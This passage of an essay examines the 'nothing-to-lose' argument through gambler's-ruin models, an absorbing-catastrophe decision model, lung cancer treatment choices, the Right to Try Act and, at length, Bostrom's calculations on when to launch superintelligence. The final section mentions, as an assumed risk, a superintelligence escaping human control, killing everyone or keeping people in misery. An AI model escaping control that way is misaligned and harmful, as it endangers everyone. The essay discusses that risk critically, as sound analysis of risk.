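Timid play costs the gambler more than half of her chance of escape, but gives her 52 extra games. To compare the two strategies, let going broke be worth 0, let reaching $16 be worth 100, and let each game played be worth v. Then

Bold play: 45 + v

Timid play: 16.7 + 53.2v

Bold and timid play are equally good when v = 28.3/52.2, or about 0.54. Bold play is better if a game is worth less than 0.54% of the value of reaching the target, and timid play is better if it is worth more. This is the same exchange rate between delay and avoidance as before, measured in games instead of years.

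Suppose that reaching the target means living another fifty years. Timid play is then better only if each game is worth more than about 99 days of life. A spin of a roulette wheel is worth far less than that. But if each game were a season in which a struggling farmer decided how much to plant, small bets could be worth more to her than the best chance of clearing her debts.

When v is close to the break-even value, a mixture of the two strategies is slightly better than either. The gambler could bet $1 at a time until she has $9 and then stake $7, returning to $1 bets if she loses. She would succeed 37% of the time and play about 15.5 games. When v is 0.54, this strategy is worth 45.6, compared with 45.5 for either bold or timid play.

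For Mr. G, v is 0 because placing more bets doesn't delay dawn or lengthen his life. The same is true of the gambler who needs $10,000 by morning. In both stories, the deadline removes any value that delay could have had, so neither shows that desperation alone makes bold play the natural response.

In the stories, gambling is also the only source of money. In another of Ross's models, the gambler can work for a dollar instead of placing a bet, and she wants to reach her target as soon as possible. If p is one half or less, she should always work, however slow the work is compared with a bet. An unfavorable bet loses money on average, which she would then have to earn back. Bold play is the fastest strategy only if she has to be broke before she can work. Even then, ruin isn't final, since she can earn a dollar and start betting again.

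Ross's theorem concerns the average length of play, but a gambler may need to last until a particular date, perhaps because help is on its way. Ross gives an example in which the gambler has $2 and wins each bet with a probability of only 0.1. With $1 bets, her chance of playing at least five games is 4.42%. If she stakes both dollars on the first game, she has a 10% chance of winning, which would leave her with $4, enough for four more $1 bets. The bold first bet therefore more than doubles her chance of lasting five games, although it reduces the average length of play from 2.5 games to 1.5.

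This can't happen at fair or favorable odds, where timid play gives the best chance of lasting any given number of games. *Timid Play when Large Bets are Profitable* (Gilat and Sudderth, 1977) strengthened an earlier result of this kind by David Freedman. It showed that, among all series of whole-dollar bets that are fair or worse, fair $1 bets give the best chance that the total amount won and lost will exceed any given sum.

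### When the safe option also leads to ruin

A gambler in a casino can stop losing money by not betting, but the agent in Yujiao Chen's model, published in June 2026, has to keep moving. (Yujiao Chen did not co-write the paper about Mr. G.) The agent's position, x, is its distance from catastrophe, an absorbing state that it enters when x reaches 0 or below. In every period the agent chooses either a safe action, which changes x by a fixed amount, or a risky one, which raises x with probability p and lowers it otherwise.

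The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gain of one unit exactly as much as it dislikes a loss of one. Its best policy follows from a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position by the values of the positions it can lead to. Let s be the change from the safe action, g the gain and l the loss from the risky one, β the discount factor, and C the penalty for catastrophe. Then, for x above 0,

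V(x) = max{ s + βV(x + s), p[g + βV(x + g)] + (1 − p)[−l + βV(x − l)] }

and V(x) = −C for x at or below 0. In words, the value of a position is the value of the better action. An action is worth the immediate change it brings plus the value of the new position, reduced by β because it comes one period later. For the risky action, this is an average over the two results.

Chen studies two regimes. In the growing regime, both actions improve the agent's position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In one case, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy plays safe in the 30 positions nearest catastrophe, where a single loss would be fatal, and gambles once the agent can survive a loss, whereas an agent that looked only one step ahead would always gamble.

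In the declining regime, both actions lose ground on average, and the risky one loses more. In Chen's main example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.40 and subtracts 50 with probability 0.60, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for catastrophe is 100,000. The safe action is better if only the next step counts, but the best policy is to gamble in the 16 positions nearest catastrophe. In all 69 declining configurations that Chen tested, the best policy was to gamble in the positions nearest catastrophe.

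Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect, but unlike the football pass, which can win the game, the gamble can only delay catastrophe. Both actions lower x on average, so the agent is certain to reach catastrophe under any policy.

From a distance of 16, the safe action ends in catastrophe at once. A losing gamble does too, but a winning one takes the agent to 46. It can then play safe twice, reaching 30 and then 14, before it has to gamble again. An agent that follows this policy of gambling near catastrophe lasts about three periods on average instead of one. With the safe action, it incurs the penalty after one period, when discounting has reduced it to 95,000. With the gambling policy, the average discounted penalty is about 86,750.

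Large bets therefore delay ruin here, whereas in Ross's theorem small bets do. The difference is how much a player can lose by being cautious. A gambler with $8 who bets $1 at a time is certain to last at least eight bets. Chen's agent loses 16 every time it plays safe, so once it is within 16 of catastrophe, playing safe is certain to end the game. Ross's gambler with $2 who must survive five games is in much the same position, because she can't last that long by taking small losses.

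### Without discounting

Chen's equation requires β to be less than 1, but setting it to 1 in the worked example shows how much of the result depends on discounting. The agent will reach catastrophe whatever it does, and without discounting the penalty is 100,000 no matter when catastrophe happens. The value of every policy therefore includes the same penalty, which can't affect the choice between them.

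Only the changes in position remain, and they sum to the agent's final position minus its starting position. The undiscounted agent therefore prefers the policy that takes it the least distance past 0. From 16, the safe action lands exactly on 0, while a losing gamble lands on −34. For an agent that starts at 16, the table compares the safe action with Chen's policy of gambling at every distance up to 16 and playing safe elsewhere.

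| Discount factor | Value of playing safe | Value of gambling near catastrophe | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −95,016 | −86,798 | Gamble |
| 0.99 | −99,016 | −97,128 | Gamble |
| 1 | −100,016 | −100,051 | Safe |

The same reversal occurs in each of the 16 positions nearest catastrophe. From a distance x, the safe action overshoots 0 by 16 − x. The gamble overshoots by 50 − x with probability 0.6, so even if a win leads to no overshoot, the average is at least 0.6 × (50 − x), which is always more than 16 − x.

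Even this preference for safety exists only because the calculation counts losses beyond the catastrophe. If 0 is a true floor, landing on −34 is no worse than landing on 0. Without discounting, every policy from a given position then has the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose either action. It loses nothing by gambling, but it also gains nothing, because the third premise of the nothing-to-lose argument, that the risky option adds some chance of escape, is false here.

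The size of the penalty also matters. In the original example, with a discount factor of 0.95, gambling from 16 saves about 8% of the penalty but loses about 29 through worse changes of position, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is greater than about 360. At 100,000, the penalty far outweighs everything else, so a small discount is enough to make the agent gamble.

Discounting is one way to make delay valuable, but the agent could also value the time itself. In Chen's model, a period of survival is worth nothing apart from the change in x. Suppose instead that each period is worth something, 0 is a true floor, and there is no discounting. An agent within 16 of catastrophe should then gamble again, because the safe action gives it one more period and the gamble gives it a chance of several.

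Discounting can also work against delay. *Discounted and Rapid Subfair Red-and-Black* (Klugman, 1977) returns to the gambler with a target, but makes the prize worth β^n if she reaches it on the nth bet. Ruin is worth 0 whenever it comes, so only success loses value with time. When the odds are unfavorable, the best strategies are those that also reach the target soonest when they succeed. The gambler with $10 should now stake $6 rather than $2, because the delay that made no difference before now reduces the value of the prize. She hurries for the same reason that Chen's agent puts off a penalty, which is that later outcomes count for less.

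## A patient with a fatal illness

Like the gambler, a patient with a deadly cancer can face a choice between a better chance of survival and more time before death. But for her, the extra time matters in itself. The nothing-to-lose argument should be most persuasive here, because the illness will probably kill her whatever she chooses.

In the 1970s, some people with lung cancer could choose between surgery and radiation. Doctors traditionally compared such treatments by how many patients were alive five years later. *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1978) argued against relying on that number. *What Are My Chances Doctor?* (O'Brien, 1986) summarizes the paper's figures for 60-year-old patients. At best, 33% of surgical patients were alive after five years, compared with 21% of those who had radiation. But the operation itself killed one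 patient in ten, and for about the first two years a patient was more likely to be alive if she had chosen radiation.

Surgery was therefore a gamble with a real price, and some writers compare the launch of superintelligence to an operation of this kind.

### When the deaths happen

A five-year survival rate measures only how many patients are alive five years after treatment. Suppose two treatments each leave 34 out of 100 patients alive at that point. The other 66 die on the day of treatment with the first, and one day short of five years with the second. The survival rate is 34% for both, but the second treatment gives 66 people almost five more years each.

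A survival curve provides the missing information by plotting the share of patients still alive at every point after treatment. For a later experiment, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) described what happens to 100 people after each treatment, with figures for the end of treatment, the first year and the fifth. The table's figures for the years in between are based on an assumed constant death rate from the first year to the fifth.

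| Time after treatment | Alive after surgery | Alive after radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 90 | 100 |
| 1 year | 68 | 77 |
| 2 years | 57 | 56 |
| 3 years | 48 | 41 |
| 4 years | 40 | 30 |
| 5 years | 34 | 22 |

Five-year survival is 12 percentage points higher with surgery than with radiation. But over those five years, surgical patients live only about five weeks longer on average (2.76 years versus 2.66). Most of surgery's advantage comes after the fifth year, because more of its patients are still alive then. In the 1982 experiment, life expectancy was 6.1 years with surgery and 4.7 with radiation.

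Patients who die in the operating room lose years of life, even though the cancer would have killed most of them anyway. If the ten who die are typical patients, they would have lived another 4.7 years on average with radiation, so together they lose 47 years. Surgery still gives patients more years on average, because the other ninety live 6.8 years each, 2.1 more than they could have expected from radiation. The operation is therefore a good bet if every year counts equally.

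### If early years count for more

Not everyone values every year equally. To allow for this, let L₁ be the average part of the first year that a patient lives through, L₂ the same for the second year, and so on, and give each year a weight w. The value of a treatment is then

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

With all the weights set to 1, this is life expectancy. In the first year, L is 0.79 for surgery and 0.885 for radiation, so surgery can come out ahead only through its gains in later years. The more a patient discounts later years, the less those gains count. The next table assumes that patients who survive five years die at a constant rate after that, chosen to match the life expectancies of 6.1 and 4.7 years.

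| Weight of each year relative to the one before | Value of surgery | Value of radiation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.10 | 4.70 | Surgery |
| 90% | 3.37 | 2.95 | Surgery |
| 70% | 1.88 | 1.87 | Almost equal |
| 60% | 1.55 | 1.61 | Radiation |

The two treatments are equally good when each year counts about 69% as much as the one before, which is very steep discounting. At 95%, the rate in the first worked example of discounting, surgery would be much better.

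A patient may also have a reason to care about a particular date. If she most wants to be at her daughter's wedding in a year, radiation gives her a 77% chance of living that long and surgery 68%. If the wedding is three years away, surgery is better, by 48% to 41%. The five-year rate is the right number only for someone whose main concern is to be alive in five years.

### Measuring the patients' attitudes

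McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker interviewed a small group of patients with operable lung cancer to find out how they valued time. The patients made hypothetical choices between a guaranteed number of years of life and a 50–50 gamble that could end in immediate death.

*Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues, 1994) uses the same method and describes it in more detail. An interviewer first asks the patient to choose between a guaranteed five years in perfect health and a coin toss that gives either ten years in perfect health or immediate death. The interviewer then changes the number of guaranteed years until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that happens at three years, three years are worth half as much to her as ten, so the first three years are worth as much as the next seven. The interviewer repeats the procedure with other gambles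 to trace the rest of the curve.

This lets us connect the interviews to the survival curves. If each year is worth 69% of the one before, a patient would accept about 1.8 certain years in place of the coin toss. A patient who would accept less should choose radiation. In the study by Stiggelbout and colleagues, 26 patients would accept 3.7 years on average, which points to surgery, although the most cautious would accept a single year. But these were mostly young men who had recovered from testicular cancer and had a very good prognosis.

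The lung cancer patients disliked the gamble much more. When McNeil and colleagues combined the patients' answers with the survival data, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of them, even though surgery offered a longer life on average. A surgeon who assumed that dying patients would take any risk for a better chance of a cure would have been wrong about those patients.

The measurements are open to doubt. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, suspected that the threat of "dying immediately" made patients look more cautious than they were, and that a 50% chance of dying within a week might have frightened them less. Someone with a moral rule against suicide might also refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of instant death, however much she valued extra years of life. Other patients might prefer a quick death in surgery to a slow one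 from cancer, which a question about years alone can't measure. In a later study, McNeil and her coauthors replaced immediate death with death after a few months.

Even a reliable answer can have several explanations. O'Brien separates three: a person may get less from each additional year, want good things sooner, or dislike gambling. The first two make the early years more valuable, while the third would make the patient cautious even if she valued all years equally.

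### Patients who prefer the gamble

Other studies have found cancer patients much more willing to take risks. In a survey described by Medical Xpress (2012), the economist Darius Lakdawalla and his coauthors offered 150 patients in treatment a choice between a treatment that would keep them alive for 18 months and one with an even chance of adding three years or nothing. Both options average 18 months, but 77% chose the gamble. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies* (2023), over half of the respondents always picked the treatment with the highest chance of survival, whatever its other drawbacks.

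Losing Lakdawalla's gamble means getting no extra time, whereas losing McNeil's means dying immediately. This difference can explain only part of why people found Lakdawalla's gamble easier to accept. In an experiment by Eraker and Sox that O'Brien reports, patients chose between one extra year of life for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none. Although the gamble carried no risk of immediate death, 61% took the certain year. When Eraker and Sox described the outcomes as harm from a drug instead of benefit, most patients preferred to gamble.

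The wording of a question also affects people's choices, even when the numbers are identical. In the 1982 experiment, 18% of respondents chose radiation when they read how many patients would live, and 44% when they read how many would die. The wording affected the doctors among them too. A patient's single answer to a question like this is not a reliable guide to their deepest values.

The patients who gambled in these studies wanted more time, so their choices don't show that they considered their remaining time worthless. They differed from the cautious patients in how much certain time they would give up for a chance of more.

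The 1978 figures are also a poor guide for patients today. Washington University in St. Louis' *Lung Cancer Stage I Decision Aid* (2023) puts the chance of dying from surgery at about 1%. If 99 of the 100 patients in the table had survived the operation and then died at the same rate as before, 75 would have been alive after a year, two fewer than with radiation. Radiation has also improved. According to MyLungCancerTeam, a study of 160 people with small tumors found that 69% of those who had focused radiation were alive after ten years, compared with 66% after surgery. AACR's *Choosing Between Lung Cancer Surgery and Radiation* describes a study that favored surgery, so it isn't settled which treatment is better, but few patients now have to choose between treatments with such different survival curves.

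### The right to try

The US Right to Try Act, which became law in May 2018, applies to people with a life-threatening illness who have exhausted the approved treatments and can't join a clinical trial. They may ask a company for an experimental drug without getting permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, which is mainly meant to find a safe dose. Supporters of the law often argued that dying patients have nothing to lose from a drug that might not work.

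Few patients have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's annual summaries have listed only a handful of drugs a year. Patients already had another route, expanded access, which, unlike the Act, requires the FDA's permission. The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 expanded access requests it received from 2012 to 2015. A more common obstacle is that the company won't supply the drug, and the Act doesn't force it to.

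Phase 1 cancer trials give some idea of what a patient might gain or lose. *Risks and Benefits of Phase 1 Oncology Trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann et al., 2005) reviewed 460 trials with almost 12,000 participants. Tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 10.6% of patients, but in only 4.4% of those in trials of a single new chemotherapy drug. The treatment killed about 0.5% of patients, and 14.3% of those with detailed records had at least one life-threatening side effect.

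The odds have improved since then. *Early Drug Development in Solid Tumours* (Chihara and colleagues, 2022) covers trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. The response rate rose from 9.6% in the first years of that period to 18% in the last, and averaged 12.2%. Treatment caused the deaths of 0.7% of patients, with no clear change over time. The response rate was 15.8% for patients who took a combination of drugs and 3.5% for those who took one drug alone.

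These numbers make the risk of being killed by the drug look surprisingly unimportant. Take a patient who expects to live six months. She has a 12.2% chance of a response that would add g months, and a 0.7% chance of dying from the drug at once. Ignoring everything else, the drug is worth taking if

0.122 × g > 0.007 × 6

which holds if a response adds more than about ten days.

But all patients bear the burden of treatment, including the large majority who don't respond. Suppose that the travel, blood tests and nausea make her six months 10% less valuable, a loss equal to 0.6 months. The condition becomes

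0.122 × g > 0.042 + 0.6

and a response now has to add more than five months. With a single drug and a response rate of 3.5%, it would have to add about 18 months. A shrinking tumor doesn't always mean a longer life, so this is a lot to ask.

Phase 1 trial results may overstate or understate how well a patient would do under the Right to Try Act. Trial participants are usually healthier than people who are too sick to qualify, and doctors watch participants more closely. But some participants receive doses too low to help, while a patient using the Act gets a drug that has already completed phase 1.

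### Time, comfort and money

The 10% in the example is invented, and the real loss can be much larger. *Chemotherapy Use, Performance Status, and Quality of Life at the End of Life* (Prigerson et al., 2015) followed patients with advanced cancer whose earlier chemotherapy had failed. The loss was greatest among those who still felt fairly well. In that group, patients who had further chemotherapy had a worse final week of life than those who didn't, and they lived no longer.

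People also give up some chance of survival for other things they value. O'Brien describes a later study by McNeil and her coauthors on cancer of the larynx. Surgery gave patients a 60% chance of living three years but took away normal speech, while radiation preserved the voice but gave them a 30% to 40% chance. A fifth of the healthy volunteers interviewed said they would choose radiation.

A patient's prospects without an experimental drug can also improve. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, Temel and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 151 patients to receive standard treatment with or without early care for their symptoms and distress. Those who got the extra care reported a better quality of life and had less aggressive treatment at the end of life. Their median survival was also longer, at 11.6 months compared with 8.9. A calculation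 based on a patient's current prospects may therefore understate what she loses by giving up such care to pursue an experimental drug.

Trying an experimental drug can also be expensive. The Right to Try Act lets companies charge patients for the direct costs of supplying a drug, and it doesn't require insurers to pay. Under some state laws, patients who take an experimental drug can also lose coverage for hospice care. If a patient has a family, they will still face the bill after the patient dies.

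For some patients, the remaining time may be worth nothing because they are in severe pain that no treatment can relieve. The first part of the nothing-to-lose argument then holds, since they lose nothing by dying earlier. But if life can become bad enough to be worth nothing, it can also become worse than that. A drug that prolongs such a life, or adds to the pain, could leave the patient worse off than an immediate death would, so death is no longer the worst possible outcome.

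### Whose choice it is

Supporters of the law argue more convincingly that the choice belongs to the patient. Only she knows whether another month at home matters more to her than a small chance of another year, and an official who turns her down imposes his own answer. They can point to Abigail Burroughs, who died of cancer in 2001 at 21 after failing to get cetuximab, an experimental drug that the FDA later approved for her type of cancer. A group her father founded sued to establish a constitutional right to experimental drugs, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007.

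The lung cancer study supports this argument as far as values are concerned. If patients with the same disease and survival curves should choose different treatments, nobody can pick the right one for a patient without asking that patient. Pauker and McNeil (1981) likewise criticize the five-year survival rate and life expectancy because neither accounts for what patients want.

But the argument works just as well if the patient has a great deal to lose. We let people take risks with things that belong to them, and her last months belong to her. She still needs an honest estimate of how the drug is likely to affect those months, which is hard to get for a drug that has passed only the first stage of testing. Telling her that she has nothing to lose makes her less likely to ask for one.

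## When to launch superintelligence if everyone alive will die anyway

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, with everyone now alive as the patient. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task, though Bostrom chooses not to define the term. Some researchers expect that the first such system would escape human control and kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on building one. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure most of the causes, including old age.

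Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. If she does nothing, she can expect to live several more months. Bypass surgery might kill her, but if it works, she gets many more years in better health. She could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, but she might die first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which suggests that people would be safe if they didn't play.

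The comparison with surgery is weaker for estimating the risk. Surgeons can estimate it from how many of their patients have died, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. Bostrom therefore has to assume the risk, and he works through values from 1% to 99%.

He also narrows the question by taking a person-affecting view and counting only the interests of people alive today. This excludes future generations and the question of whether anybody has consented to the operation. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

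### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and the average person lives another 1,400 years (roughly 1/0.0007). If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching gives people more years on average when

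(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In the break-even formula, W is 40, S is 1,400 and b is 0, so the launch breaks even at a 2.9% chance of success. Bostrom counts all 40 years rather than assuming there is nothing to lose, but they make little difference because success is worth 35 times as much.

The general version uses hazards and allows life to get better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching when

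x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

For 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.

| Quality of life after success | Highest tolerable risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest tolerable risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 33% limit is the one to compare with 97%, because it assumes a superintelligence that helps with many diseases but doesn't stop aging. A third is still a very large risk to take with everyone's life. But the two figures differ only because of a guess about medicine, which knowledge about AI safety wouldn't settle.

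In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several commenters said that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to illustrate that launching could raise life expectancy even at high risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite.

The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One commenter supposed that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the tolerable risk would drop to roughly one in 80,000. A less extreme case is more troubling for the model. If a tenth of the population gets the treatment and the rest gain nothing, the average is 176 years and the tolerable risk is still 77%. Nine people in ten would face a 77% chance of immediate death so that the tenth could live for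 centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside his paper's scope.

A commenter raised a related objection to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. The commenter thought that almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level under the stated assumptions. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.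 This is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but in making it he concedes that an average isn't enough to judge whether a deal is acceptable, and his later models still use averages.

Other commenters objected to the model's assumption that death is the worst result of a failed launch. A superintelligence could also keep people alive in misery, or help a small group enslave everyone else. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 88%. If every failure did, it would fall to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that an AI that escaped our control might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of losing control could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

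### Waiting for a safer launch

Most people would want a third option, which is to launch later when the risk is lower. Bostrom adds this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year. If the risk is p₀ today and falls by a fraction g each year, the risk of a launch after t years is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

and the number of years that people can expect to live is

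E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the time that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living long enough to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then r is 0.105. With m₀ at 0.025 and m₁ at 0.0007, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk falls to that level after 9.4 years.

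| Years of waiting | People still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving until and through the launch | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 years |
| 9.4 | 79% | 18.6% | 64% | 910 years |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 years |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 46% | 668 years |

Once the risk is down to 18.6%, another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is no reason to wait.

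Life expectancy is not very sensitive to the launch date near the optimum. Waiting 20 years instead of the optimal 9.4 reduces it by about a tenth and cuts the risk of extinction by two-thirds. Anyone who cares even slightly about something the model omits, such as future generations, might accept that loss. A commenter calculated a similar case with an initial risk of 20%. The best wait is eight months, but people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy would wait 11 years.

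Assuming a constant hazard also makes waiting look worse than it is. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die every year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, compared with 2.5% in the model. Most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short delay than in the model. With a constant hazard at the real figure, the threshold in the example would be about 6% and the best wait about 20 years. But the hazard will rise as the people alive now age, so the best wait for them is somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

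Making the prize larger than 1,400 years of life has little effect on when to launch. In the worked example, a prize of a billion years shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. One commenter thought that a million or a billion years would lead the model to recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. But once the prize is large enough, the timing depends on the chance of reaching it, which a longer life doesn't change. A smaller prize has more effect. If success brings only 60 years, people should wait until the risk is 6.4%, which takes about 19.5 years.

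### Fast and slow safety progress

Faster progress in reducing the risk makes each year of waiting more valuable, which lowers p* and lengthens the wait. But it also brings the risk down to any given level sooner, which shortens the wait.

When progress is slow, the first effect dominates. If the risk falls by 1% a year, p* is 69%. With an initial risk of 50%, people should launch at once, because they would die off faster than the launch became safer. The same is true for any rate below about 2.3% a year.

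When progress is fast, the second effect outweighs the first. If the risk halves every year, p* is only 3.4%, but the risk falls to that level in 3.9 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the wait is 1.7 years. The longest wait, at rates of about 7% or 8% a year, is only 9.6 years.

If the initial risk is 95% and safety work lowers it by 1% a year, the best wait is longer, at 31.4 years. Bostrom's published table lists 14.3, an error that a commenter found by recalculating it. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

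The advice to launch immediately when safety progress is slow depends on the initial risk. It is a reasonable form of the nothing-to-lose argument, since the odds will never get much better and people are dying in the meantime. But a person who sees little progress may also conclude that the initial risk is higher than she thought. At 1% progress a year, raising that risk from 50% to 80% changes the best wait from nothing to 14.3 years. The model treats the initial risk and the rate of progress as independent, though estimates of the two usually rest on the same evidence.

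### Discounting and better lives

So far, a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as next year. Bostrom then applies a 3% discount rate, so each year counts about 97% as much as the one before. This discount comes on top of the chance of dying, which the hazards already cover.

Discounting shrinks the prize dramatically. The 1,400 years are now worth only 32.6 of today's years, while the 40 years are still worth 18.2. The tolerable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. When he can also choose the date, the threshold becomes

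p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + ρ)

where ρ is the discount rate. A higher ρ makes the threshold lower, so discounting always delays the launch. In the example, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also better. Bostrom considers a case where each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now. An impatient person then has a reason to hurry, because every year of waiting delays the improvement. With an initial risk of 50% falling by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the optimal wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

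Bostrom explains the reversal by the size of the improvement, but his formulas show that the pace of safety work matters too. Discounting brings the launch forward only if life afterward is better than life now by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

Later life has to be only 1.23 times as good if the risk falls by 10% a year, but 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1% a year. Doubling the quality of life is therefore not enough when an initial risk of 80% falls by 1% a year. In that case, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 22 years to 31.

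Suppose that life after a successful launch were infinitely better than life now. Our present lives would count for nothing in comparison, and it would seem that we should take the gamble immediately. But in the limit, the threshold is

p* = (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk reaches 34%. If the risk is 50% today, people should still wait more than three years, because the only thing they have to lose is the chance to make the same bet at better odds. The roulette player and the lung cancer patient in the earlier examples did not have the option to wait.

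### If later years are worth less

A person may also think that her thousandth year would add less to her life than her fiftieth, even if she doesn't discount the future. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them at once. He models this by adjusting the total number of years for discounting and quality, then raising the result to a power below 1. His middle value for that power is 0.74, which comes from studies in which people made choices about how long to live.

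With that value, a person would accept 3.9 certain years instead of an even chance of living ten years or dying immediately. This is close to the 3.7 years that the recovered cancer patients would accept on average. The same value lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 93% in the original choice between 40 years and 1,400, and from 33% to 26% when success brings only 60 years. The most cautious of those patients, who would have accepted a single certain year, would still tolerate a risk of about 66% for 1,400 years.

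The table gives the best wait for an initial risk of 50%. Each column after the second changes one more assumption.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life after launch also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
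| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

People who disagree about all of these values can still agree on a launch date to within about a year if safety work is fast, but if it is slow, the date depends heavily on their values. A commenter complained that he didn't know what to conclude from recommended waits that ranged from zero to a thousand years. Bostrom had already advised readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. That is sensible, but it means the conclusions have to come from general patterns, and the clearest pattern is that the best launch date depends on how fast safety work progresses, which nobody has measured.

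### A pause before deployment

The next version no longer assumes that safety work proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, so safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods will also work on AGI. In the second, AGI exists but its developers haven't deployed it widely, so researchers can study it directly and use it in their work.

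He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year. The rate is 5% or 10% for the next five years and 2% after that.

If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, an initial risk of 50% is down to 39% when AGI arrives. The best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the period when risk falls quickly, and it lowers the risk to 20%. Another year would lower it by only one more percentage point.

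In Bostrom's calculation, people who could also speed up the first phase would skip it and build AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would accept six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no data. If the risk kept falling at 5% a year after AGI arrived, the same pause would lower it only from 39% to 36%. A commenter who favored halting development objected that nobody has any idea how to control a superintelligence. The burst might also come later than Bostrom assumes if researchers need years to understand the system, and rushing through the first phase would then use up time without reducing the risk much.

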